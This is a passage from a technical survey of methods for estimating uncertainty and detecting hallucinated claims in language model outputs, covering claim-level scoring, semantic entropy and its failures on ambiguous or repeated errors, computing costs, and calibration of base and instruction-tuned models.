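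Even an AUROC of 0.77 leaves many errors undetected. When the best method in *MUCH* wrongly flagged 10% of the true units, it caught 48% of the false ones. About 30% of the units were false, so in 100 units it would flag 14 of the 30 false ones and 7 of the 70 true ones. If 80% of its warnings had to be correct, it could catch only about 7 of the 30 false units.

None of these three studies applied both sample agreement and token probability to the same claims in long outputs. *DECK* (2026) proposes doing so by giving each claim one score based on the share of samples that support it and another based on the probability of its tokens. The two scores could reveal different errors, but the experiments in *DECK* cover only short answers with a single fact each.

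### From many scores to one

Someone deciding whether to use an output at all needs one score for the whole of it. The right way to combine the parts depends on what that score should predict. If the output is useful only when every claim is true, the relevant quantity is the probability that all n claims are true together. For independent claims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is the product

P(all true) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

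Ten independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each are all true only 35% of the time. If the ten claims stand or fall together, the probability is 0.9. Without knowing how they depend on one another, one can say only that

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ,

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. For the ten claims, the range runs from 0 to 0.9. The probability is 0 if exactly one claim is false every time, though never the same one.

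Real errors tend to cluster. Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies had about five claims per sentence, and 72% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about 20% of the sentences would be entirely true, but 46% were. In *MUCH*, about 78% of the answers would contain at least one false unit if errors were independent, but Dentan and colleagues found that 60% did. The 20% and 78% figures are approximate because they ignore how the number of claims varies between sentences and between answers. Some of the clustering comes from differences between subjects. If the confidence scores reflect that a subject is obscure, the remaining errors may be closer to independent.

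*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses the product to judge agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The method splits the claim that the agent did its task into parts that all have to be true. For a repair to a program, the parts might be that the bug is gone and that the change caused no new ones. A language model estimates the probability of each part from the record of the agent's actions, and the method multiplies the estimates. The product is suitable here because the task fails if any part fails. King and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying treats the parts as independent given the record. They also found that the estimates improved because the parts were scored separately and the scores combined, and that splitting the task was not enough by itself.

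An average is better for predicting what share of the claims is true. The expected share doesn't depend on whether the errors are independent; for ten claims at 0.9, it is 90% either way. Bouchard and colleagues compared several rules for predicting the accuracy of whole outputs, and the plain average worked best overall. Using only the lowest claim score reduced the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, but may still be sensible where a single false claim could do serious harm.

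An output with more claims is more likely to contain an error, even if each claim is just as reliable. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer financial questions, sorted one model's responses into four groups by their number of claims. The share of responses with at least one claim that was false or impossible to verify rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most. Yet such claims made up only 3.6% to 4.6% of all claims in every group. Multiplying the claim scores would reflect this effect of length, unlike averaging them.

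Better scores for single claims don't always produce better scores for whole outputs. The table shows the range, across the five models in the study by Bouchard and colleagues, of the correlation between confidence and accuracy. For the question-based method, it includes the version that measures how rarely the new answers contradict one another.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
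| Claims checked against samples, averaged | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Questions about claims, averaged | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Sentences checked against samples, averaged | 0.25 to 0.50 | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| BERTScore between whole outputs | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |

On biographies, BERTScore did almost as well as the averaged claims for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, without splitting the outputs. It was useless for science and geography. On those two subjects, the questions had the highest correlation or came within 0.01 of it for every model, although they were the worst claim-level method in the first table of this section. Perhaps the answers reflect how well a model knows a subject overall, and averaging about 25 of them removes much of the noise that makes a single claim's score unreliable.

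Token scores also have to be combined into a score for each small unit. Amit and colleagues found that adding up the tokens' log-probabilities ranked units best, and Dentan and colleagues got their best results with the equivalent product of probabilities. As with long mathematical solutions, part of the advantage may come from length.

### What separate scores lose

Entropies of separate facts don't simply add up to the entropy of the whole. For the Tarnvik Bridge, the place, year and designer have entropies of 0, 0.67 and 1.61, which add up to 2.28. The entropy of the complete descriptions is only 1.61. For the year Y and the designer D, the relation is

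H(Y, D) = H(Y) + H(D) − I(Y; D),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one fact reduces the uncertainty about the other. In the five samples, Berg, Dahl and Holm always come with 1904, and Lund and Moe with 1911. Anyone who knows the designer therefore also knows the year. The mutual information is 0.67, and the sum of the separate entropies counts that uncertainty twice.

Five samples are too few to show whether the model links the two facts. Each designer appears only once, so every designer would seem to determine the year even if the model picked the two independently. Two years and five designers make ten possible pairs, and five samples can include at most half of them. The uncertainty of a single fact is much easier to estimate, which is a practical reason to score facts separately.

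The lost connection matters when a program builds a new text from separate claims. Suppose a model pairs 1904 with Berg 40% of the time, 1911 with Lund 30% of the time, and 1911 with Moe 30% of the time. The most likely year is 1911 and the most likely designer is Berg, so a text built from the most likely version of each fact would describe a bridge that appears in none of the samples. Removing doubtful claims from a single output avoids this particular problem, because the remaining claims occurred together.

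### Computing costs

The methods that Bouchard and colleagues compared differ much more in the computation they need than in accuracy. The table applies their formulas to an output with five sentences and 25 claims, assuming ten samples, one question per claim or two per sentence, and six answers to each question. Generations are all the texts that a language model has to write besides the output being tested, including the lists of claims.

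| Method | Extra generations | Comparisons between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked against samples | 10 | 50 |
| Sentences checked against the closest sentence in each sample | 10 | 250 |
| Claims checked against samples | 11 | 250 |
| Claims in a graph | 31 | 750 |
| Questions about sentences | 65 | 50 |
| Questions about claims | 176 | 125 |

(The paper lists about 250 comparisons for questions about claims, but its formula gives 125 with these settings.)

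Generating an answer to a question can take much less compute than generating a sample, since an answer may be a few words long, while a sample is a full output of roughly 80 to 155 words. On one modest graphics processor, the comparisons for one model and dataset took about 2.5 hours when the claims were checked directly and 7.5 hours with the graph. Checking every claim against every claim in the samples would have taken about 6,250 comparisons per prompt, so the researchers left that method out.

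Since samples beyond the fifth add little accuracy, a user can halve most of these figures by stopping at five. Checking claims against five samples takes six extra generations and 125 comparisons. This seems the best method in the table for someone who needs claim scores and can see only a model's text.

Token probabilities are far cheaper. Dentan and colleagues measured the time each method took as a share of the time the models needed to write the answers:

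| Method | Extra time | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.5% | 0.737 |
| SAR, which gives more weight to important tokens | 22.4% | 0.746 |
| CCP, which combines token probabilities with an entailment model | 124% | 0.772 |

The most accurate method scores 0.035 higher than token entropy but more than doubles the total time. The splitting program accounts for only 0.2% of that time. According to Dentan and colleagues, splitting with a language model takes at least as much computation as writing the answer, because the model has to write out all the claims again. Their program is less flexible than a language model, and many of its units make no sense outside the answer, so the entailment model also needs the surrounding words.

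Repeated sampling is often impractical for agents, since one run can be long and expensive and may change files or send messages. King and colleagues therefore estimate confidence from the record of a single run. The best version of their method costs $0.04 to $0.07 per estimate.

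## Variation without error, and error without variation

Methods that compare samples treat disagreement as a sign that the model is wrong, and agreement as a sign that it is right. This inference rests on three premises:

1. The question has one right answer, so answers with different meanings cannot all be correct.
2. Samples that differ in content contradict one another, and the difference isn't just that one includes more detail.
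3. When a model doesn't know the answer, its mistakes vary from sample to sample.

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the inference as a whole. They drew 30 samples per prompt, five at each of six temperatures, on eight datasets of questions, news summaries and database queries. Their most practical hypothesis is that a correct sample resembles the model's other samples more than an incorrect one does. This was true on average in all eight datasets. On three of them, a confidence score built from the similarities had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85.

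The test partly guaranteed this result for questions and summaries, because it counted a sample as correct if the sample shared enough words with the reference text. Correct samples therefore had to share words with one another too. The database queries are better evidence, because a query counted as correct only if it returned the right data. Even so, the result holds only on average, and there can be many exceptions. If 29 of 30 samples name the same wrong designer for a bridge, the one correct sample is the least similar to the rest.

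### Several right answers

A model asked "What is a date?" several times might describe a fruit in one sample, a day in the calendar in another and a romantic meeting in a third. Ilia and Aziz (2024) use this question in *Variability Need Not Imply Error* to show that semantic entropy can give the same score to a model whose answers are all reasonable and to one whose answers are all nonsense, because in both cases every sample has a different meaning.

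They propose to judge each sample separately and count the acceptable ones. With N samples, their score is

PROBAR = (number of samples that are adequate answers to the prompt) / N.

If eight of ten samples are adequate, PROBAR is 0.8, however many different things those eight samples mean.

Ilia and Aziz tested the score on four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using ten samples per prompt. For one dataset, the models answered questions about a passage, and half of the questions were ambiguous. In one story, a mother finds a red book and later a green one, and the question is "What colour was it?" Another dataset contains 1,070 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, which the models answered from memory. In the last task, the models predicted the next word of a text. People had supplied about 40 acceptable continuations for each text. A newer Mistral model judged whether the samples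 were adequate, without seeing the reference answers.

PROBAR had a higher AUROC than entropy, semantic entropy and a version of P(True) in nearly every comparison. For 50 ambiguous questions, the researchers also sorted the samples by hand into groups with the same meaning. Semantic entropy based on these groups still did worse than PROBAR with its automatic judge, so mistakes in grouping don't explain the difference.

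However, the comparison also favours PROBAR because its judge brings in knowledge from a second model, which may help it detect a wrong answer that all the samples share. PROBAR also did better on the unambiguous questions, where a variety of right answers can't explain its advantage. The experiments lack a useful control in which the judge is given the output under test without any samples.

The researchers also divided semantic entropy by its maximum for the number of groups found. Ten samples split evenly between two meanings therefore get the same score as ten samples with ten different meanings. This discards the number of meanings, which Kuhn and colleagues had found to be a good predictor of errors. The experiments therefore show that checking samples can work better than measuring their spread, but they do not show how much of the gain comes from allowing several right answers.

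Other studies confirm that the usual scores work less well when a question has several correct answers. *MAQA* (2024) found lower AUROCs on such questions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), correct answers to them had higher uncertainty than correct answers to questions with only one correct answer, so they were harder to tell apart from errors.

Ambiguous questions can instead make a model's uncertainty look low because, according to *Why Don't You Know?*, the model often settles on one interpretation and answers consistently. This probably explains why *MAQA* found a smaller drop in AUROC on AmbigQA than on its own questions. In Ilia and Aziz's tests on AmbigQA, the samples also differed mostly in wording, and PROBAR did not beat the other scores for one of the four models.

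*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) gives examples of correct answers with high semantic entropy. One question asks for a reason South Carolina gave for leaving the Union. Six of the nine samples mention slavery and three mention states' rights. Another question asks where hydrogen peroxide in the body comes from. The output under test correctly says that cells produce it, but one sample answers "Catalase", an enzyme that breaks hydrogen peroxide down, so the high entropy in this case partly reflects real confusion.

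A third question is what the border between India and Pakistan is called. Some samples give only the Line of Control, while others also give the International Border as the name for the rest. As with the two BSkyB launch dates, semantic entropy counts these answers as different in meaning, although they don't contradict one another.

### Details that only one sample mentions

The prompt in CLUE's Apple example asks for a single sentence, with details, about the company's founder. A sentence has room for only a few details, and each output includes different ones. Only one mentions that the co-founder Ronald Wayne sold his stake soon after the founding. This is true, but its uncertainty, 7.965, is the highest of all the concepts that Wang and colleagues list. If the output that mentions the sale fully supports it, the others must have entailment scores of about 0.0001 or less. CLUE's classifier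 evidently treats leaving out the sale as a near-certain contradiction of it.

If a sample doesn't mention a claim, we can choose whether to count that against the claim, and the choice can change the score completely. The table compares three scores for claims about the Tarnvik Bridge, using new details and five samples. SpanUQ uses the last score to label its training data.

| Claim | Support | Contradict | Silent | Share that don't support it | Share that contradict it | Contradictions among samples that mention it |
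|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg designed it. | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It is 300 metres long. | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| It carries a railway. | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Counting missing support makes the three claims look equally doubtful. Counting only contradictions gives no reason to doubt the railway claim, even if the model made it up. The first score raises a false alarm if the railway is real, and the other two scores miss an error if it isn't.

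The case for penalizing omission is that models probably repeat well-known facts more often than details they have just invented. Suppose a biography contains 80 true details and 20 invented ones, and a second sample leaves out 40% of the true details and 90% of the invented ones. Of the 50 details it omits, 18 are false, compared with only 2 of the 50 it repeats. Omission would be good evidence of error here, even though most of the omitted details are true.

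Experiments support this reply. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, scores that treated a sample's failure to mention a claim as evidence against it detected errors better than scores that didn't. Ilia and Aziz found a similar difference when a language model compared answers with a passage. The model's judgements agreed with human judgements 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often when it was asked whether the passage supported the answer than when it was asked whether the passage did not contradict it.

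Some of the evidence is circular, though, because a true idea can also be labeled an error when the reference answer omits it. In CLUE's error-detection test, a concept counts as a hallucination if the reference answer doesn't support it. For a question about what the name "Meister" means in German, the reference answer is "master". CLUE gives the concept "Use of Meister as a surname" the highest uncertainty in its list, 1.371. Meister is a real surname, but the reference answer doesn't include this, so the concept's support is only 0.073. With a threshold of 0.1, the test would label this true concept a hallucination and count CLUE's high uncertainty as a correct detection. Bouchard and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, which cover far more facts, so this problem should be smaller in their study.

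Farquhar and colleagues largely avoid the choice by asking the model directly about a detail, because a new answer to a question about Wayne's stake will almost always mention the stake.

### The same mistake in every sample

A model that has learned a false fact can repeat it in every sample. Li, Dai and Li had Llama 3 8B answer each question ten times and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were word-for-word identical every time. Pawar and colleagues found much higher shares, but they counted all errors whose samples fell into a single group of similar meaning.

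Tan and colleagues tested several kinds of detector on these repeated errors. They compared two sets of questions with the same number of errors. All 15 extra samples repeated the error in one set and varied in the other. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
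| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, because they score zero and no correct answer can score lower. The other methods' drop in performance is more informative because it does not follow from the definition. Token probabilities are often high for repeated errors, so they also give little warning.

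The last method gives the answer to a second model and trains another classifier on that model's internal states. It works because different models often make different mistakes, but it needs labelled answers and access to the internal states of both models. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. The classifier trained on Llama's states alone reached 0.874, so nearly all of the gain came from the second model.

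When a model reasons before answering, repeated errors may make up a larger share of the errors that remain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) studied two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems eight times in each mode.

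Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem agree. If n of the samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), over all wrong answers a.

For example, if five samples are wrong, three with the answer 12 and two with the answer 15, C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4.

Reasoning raised the average C in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For the smaller model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on maths problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on four-option science questions. The confidence intervals for single combinations are wide, so the consistent direction matters more than any one figure. When the comparison was limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, C still rose in all nine combinations that had enough of them. The increase therefore isn't just because the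 problems the model still gets wrong with reasoning are harder.

Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Users see fewer errors, but agreement among samples is a weaker sign that an answer is right on problems that are hard for the model. Token probabilities can also mislead. When the 8-billion-parameter model answered without reasoning, answers with a higher log-probability were more likely to be correct, but with reasoning they were more likely to be wrong.

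*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) concludes from this kind of failure that most current methods measure a model's consistency with itself rather than its correctness. This is an accurate description of what the methods calculate, but they can still be useful because consistency and correctness are correlated on many tasks. Anyone using them has to measure that correlation again for each new model and task.

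### Training a model to vary its mistakes

Li, Dai and Li tried to make repeated errors detectable by changing the model itself. They fine-tuned models, or trained them further on new examples, to phrase answers in more ways. They hoped that an answer's meaning would then change if the model hadn't learned the answer and stay the same if it had.

They used two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate example answers, which were several paraphrases of the correct answer to each question. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned to prefer a list of varied paraphrases over a list of nearly identical answers.

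Before the training, the model answered "Orange" every time it was asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. The correct answer is white. After the training, its nine samples included deep blue, black and gold, and crimson and gold. All were still wrong, but the semantic entropy was high. When asked which substance electrolysis splits into oxygen and hydrogen, the trained model kept answering water, in many different phrasings.

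The experiments used three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three sets of questions. The table averages the published results over the nine combinations.

| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 40.5% |
| Ordinary SFT, one answer per question | 0.736 | 35.5% |
| SFT with paraphrases | 0.749 | 38.6% |
| DPO with varied lists | 0.746 | 41.0% |
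| SFT with paraphrases, then DPO | 0.761 | 38.5% |

Combining SFT with paraphrases and DPO gave the highest AUROC, but ordinary SFT produced about half of the same gain over the untrained models. Both versions that used SFT with paraphrases also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Training can raise AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect, so this drop makes their gains harder to interpret. DPO alone improved detection without reducing accuracy, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

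At a threshold that accepted 80% of the correct answers, SFT with paraphrases reduced the share of missed errors from 33.7% to 19.0% on questions from Google searches, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on questions from Wikipedia. The training evidently made many repeated errors detectable, but not all. Sampling the original models at higher temperatures didn't produce the same improvement, although this comparison favours fine-tuning because it uses the best fine-tuned version in each case.

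The trained model's uncertainty may differ from the original model's. None of the nine new samples about the Broncos contains "Orange", the mistake that the method should have exposed. Li, Dai and Li also used the trained models' entropy to predict the original models' errors. They describe the signal as transferable, but the original model's own entropy had a higher AUROC in five of the nine combinations.

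### Two kinds of uncertainty in the same samples

Aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a future coin toss, would remain even with complete knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as not knowing who designed a bridge. Both make a model's samples vary, but only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the model's knowledge.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, write the total uncertainty of a given model as a sum:

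total = H(p) + average of KL(p ‖ q).

Here p is the given model's distribution over meanings, and H(p) is its entropy, which they call aleatoric. The second term, the epistemic one, compares p with the distributions q of other possible models, giving more weight to models that fit the training data better. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. The table gives three invented examples.

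| Question | Given model | Other models | Entropy | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | 50% yes | All say 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Was the designer Berg or Dahl? | 50% Berg | Half say 90% Berg, half 10% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Was the builder Holm or Lund? | 99% Holm | Half say 99% Holm, half 1% | 0.06 | 2.25 |

Samples from the given model reveal only p. They look the same for the coin and the designer, although the model lacks knowledge only about the designer. For the builder, the samples nearly always agree, and only the other models show that the answer is doubtful.

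Semantic entropy is the aleatoric term in this formula, but "aleatoric" is a misleading name. The entropy of the designer question is 0.69 because the model doesn't know a fact that people could look up. That uncertainty would remain in the world only if the model's probabilities were right. Aichberger and colleagues' method replaces important words in an answer to find likely alternatives with a different meaning. This can improve the entropy estimate, but it doesn't measure the divergence from other models.

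When a question is clear and has only one right answer, any spread of meanings in the model's answers must come from its ignorance or its random choices, so entropy works reasonably well. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that current methods perform well on such questions but close to chance on ambiguous ones.

Nobody can average over every language model that fits the training data, so researchers use a few existing models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looked at the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty according to a single model's samples. Among these, models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on correct ones. Comparing models can't reveal a mistake that all of them have learned, perhaps from the same websites.

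Another option is to measure the ambiguity of the question separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even combining several uncertainty scores doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and that adding a classifier for ambiguous questions improved the prediction of errors. The improvement was largest on a set of yes-or-no questions. When one of these questions was ambiguous, both answers counted as correct, so variation between samples didn't indicate an error.

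*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that methods should measure ambiguity from the interpretations of a question, without generating answers. If each interpretation leads to exactly one answer, and different interpretations lead to different answers, the answers add no information about the ambiguity. Measuring interpretations doesn't help with a clear question that has many right answers, such as a request to name a Norwegian bridge. The paper doesn't address such questions.

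### Stories, where variation is the goal

Someone who asks for a thousand stories usually wants them to differ. Wang and colleagues adapted CLUE to measure this diversity. Counting different words can't show whether stories vary in a broader feature such as tone, so the user chooses a feature and lists M versions of it, such as happy, sad, humorous, serious and romantic tones. CLUE then calculates the uncertainty U of each version over N stories. A low value means most of the stories have that tone.

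Wang and colleagues combine the results in two ways. The first is the harmonic mean of the uncertainties:

diversity = M / (1/U(c₁) + … + 1/U(c_M)).

The other assigns each story to the tone with the highest entailment score. If n(cⱼ) stories have tone cⱼ, the diversity is the entropy of the shares:

diversity = −Σ (n(cⱼ)/N) log (n(cⱼ)/N).

One test of the measures used 1,000 stories that a language model wrote in a happy tone. The uncertainties were 0.037 for happy, 0.241 for romantic, 0.284 for humorous, 2.949 for serious and 7.216 for sad. The classifier identified the intended tone, but it also labeled most of the stories romantic and humorous, so the five tones aren't mutually exclusive. The harmonic mean of the five uncertainties is only 0.142 because the smallest one dominates it.

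They then compared this set with two more varied ones. The last column gives the entropy that the intended tones would have if the classifier made no mistakes.

| 1,000 stories | Harmonic mean | Entropy | Entropy of the intended tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All happy | 0.142 | 0.319 | 0 |
| 600 happy, 100 of each other tone | 0.903 | 1.286 | 1.228 |
| 200 of each tone | 1.215 | 1.594 | 1.609 |

Both measures put the sets in the right order. The entropy is close to its ideal value for the two mixed sets. For the happy stories, it is 0.319 instead of the ideal 0. A classifier that put about one story in ten under a single other tone would produce this value.

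Three sets with very different mixtures are an easy test, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare the measures with human judgements of diversity. The harmonic mean is also reliable only if the list of tones is complete. If all 1,000 stories were horror stories, a tone not on the list, and each of the five listed tones had an uncertainty of 7, the harmonic mean would be 7, far higher than for the evenly mixed set. The entropy would be zero as long as the classifier assigned every horror story to the same tone, so entropy seems the safer measure.

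## Calibration: whether the share of samples matches the chance of being right

A confidence score can rank answers in the right order and still overstate how likely they are to be correct. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of 50 easy questions and 40% of 50 hard ones. The table compares three confidence scores for the 100 answers.

| Score | Easy questions | Hard questions | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
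|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70% | 40% | 0.65 | 0 |
| Inflated | 95% | 80% | 0.65 | 32.5 points |
| Same for every answer | 55% | 55% | 0.50 | 0 |

The inflated score ranks the answers just as well as the accurate one, but anyone who believed it would expect about 88 correct answers instead of 55. Sampling at a low temperature can inflate the shares like this. If a one-word answer has two options with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at temperature 0.5 produces the more likely one about 84% of the time.

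The third score is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) got something close to it in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* when they corrected the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions. They used Platt scaling, which uses answers already labelled right or wrong to fit an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. The expected calibration error was only 0.013, but the AUROC was 0.495.

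### Turning samples into a forecast

Nakkiran and colleagues studied whether, without any such correction, the share of samples that give an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. In their theory, a function B assigns every output to one of a fixed number of classes, for example by meaning. As in semantic entropy, the probability of a class is the total probability of the texts in it. The model's prediction is the most probable class, and its confidence is that class's probability. The model is calibrated for B if, at every confidence level c, a share c of its predictions match the class of the reference text. Among questions where its confidence is 70%, for example, 70% of its predictions should be right.

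The function B can group texts by properties other than meaning, such as length or language, and a model may be calibrated for one choice of B but not for another.

### Why miscalibration would leave an easy improvement unused

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict large amounts of text. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the actual text. Suppose that on questions with 70% confidence, the top answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the total probability of the top class from 0.7 to 0.6, and raising everything else in proportion from 0.3 to 0.4, would increase the loss by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 on 60% of the questions and reduce it by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 on the other 40%. The average loss would fall by about 0.023.

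Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version, that a model is perfectly calibrated for B exactly when no adjustment of the following kind reduces its loss. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every text in the top class by a factor m, which depends only on the model's confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

A language model can't adjust whole texts directly, because it chooses one token at a time. It has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

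1 + (m − 1) × g,

and then rescale, where g is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the top class. In the example, m is 0.643. Suppose the question is when the Tarnvik Bridge opened, and the model can begin its answer with "1904", "1911" or "The". The value of g is 1 for "1904" and 0 for "1911". It is 0.7 for "The", which doesn't commit the model to a year. After rescaling, "1904" becomes a seventh less likely and "1911" a third more likely, while the probability of "The" stays the same. The model corrects the year in those answers later, when it reaches the token for the year.

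The model therefore needs a good estimate of g at every step, including before the first token. In other words, it has to be able to predict what kind of answer it will give. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjustment from g and the original token probabilities, but a change that is simple to compute may still be hard to learn. The full argument has three steps with different levels of support:

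| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict the class of its own answer, it can easily learn the adjustment. | Proof that the adjustment is simple to compute, not that training finds it |
| Pretraining uses up every easily learned improvement. | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker result in earlier work |
| If no adjustment reduces the loss, the model is calibrated. | Full proof |

The second step also assumes that the test questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most texts repeat a mistake, a model that matches those texts will repeat it with high confidence.

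### Tests on base models

The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and style of answer. The models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained maths problems, one at school level and one mostly at competition level. The other two were TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence or, for the maths problems, after writing out their reasoning.

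For each question, the researchers drew 50 samples at temperature 1, with five worked examples in the prompt. A program extracted the final result from most of the maths answers, while a language model shortened and grouped the others.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, whether in short phrases or in sentences. Size made little difference. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Small models get more questions wrong, but their samples also disagree with each other more.

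The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism. They gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small set of extra trainable parameters and trained them to predict, from the question alone, how their own answers would be distributed. The original model tended to be well calibrated where this training worked well and poorly calibrated where it worked badly, which was mostly for answers with written reasoning. The test is good evidence for the theory because it predicts calibration without using any correct answers, but it covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset.

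The results depend on having many samples. If a model spreads its probability evenly over twenty surnames, its true confidence in each is 5%. With five samples, the most common surname always has a share of at least 20%, so even a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident on such questions. Most of the error detectors in earlier sections use only five to twenty samples.

### Instruction tuning

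People mostly use models further trained to follow instructions. Many of these models were miscalibrated in the tests, and they were usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

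The 2025 version of the paper attributes the damage to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The abstract of the later conference version attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The later wording fits the Mistral comparison better, because DPO trains a model on fixed pairs of outputs and does not need it to generate new ones during training.

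Rewarding a model for correct answers would make it overconfident. Suppose the best available evidence gives Berg a 60% chance of being the designer and Dahl 40%. A model that samples the two names in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always answers Berg is right 60% of the time, so it earns more reward. But all its samples then agree on an answer that has only a 60% chance of being right.

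In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on maths problems with a reward for correct results. On competition problems, the model's average confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The calibration error from overconfidence alone rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence was present before this training.

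They also prove that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct text. In their proposition, they claim that every optimal solution does this, which is too strong because dividing the probability among several correct texts earns the same reward.

Training with such rewards doesn't always make calibration much worse. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), it changed the average calibration error over four sets of questions from 0.173 to 0.186 for a Llama model, from 0.259 to 0.258 for a Qwen model and from 0.201 to 0.206 for a Mistral model. These errors can't be compared directly with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues define confidence as e raised to the power of minus the semantic entropy. When samples split 70% to 30% between two answers, this formula gives a confidence of 54%, so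 a model whose shares were perfectly calibrated would look underconfident.

Yu and colleagues then added a second reward based on agreement. A sample that agrees with a share *a* of the other samples receives a reward of *a* if it is correct and 1 − *a* if it is wrong. This encourages correct samples to agree with the others and wrong samples to differ from them. Li, Dai and Li's training on paraphrases has a similar aim. The average calibration error fell to between 0.108 and 0.130 for the three models, and the AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.09. Accuracy stayed close to that of the models trained on correctness alone, except on the questions used for training, where the Llama model's accuracy was about four percentage points lower.

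### Reasoning before the answer

Written reasoning, known as chain of thought, also made models poorly calibrated on the maths problems, even base models. Nakkiran and colleagues expected this, because a model usually can't predict the result of a hard calculation before doing it.

The base models became underconfident. On the school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often a large share of the samples gave other answers. For example, if 30 of 50 samples reach the right result and the other 20 make scattered mistakes, the confidence is 60%. That is much too low if the most common answer is right on nearly all such problems.

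Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school-level problems but overconfident on the harder set. A single correction for "reasoning models" would therefore worsen calibration on one of the two sets. Amit and colleagues found that reasoning also worsened the ranking of errors inside an answer, though they used token probabilities instead of shares of samples.

### From whole answers to single claims

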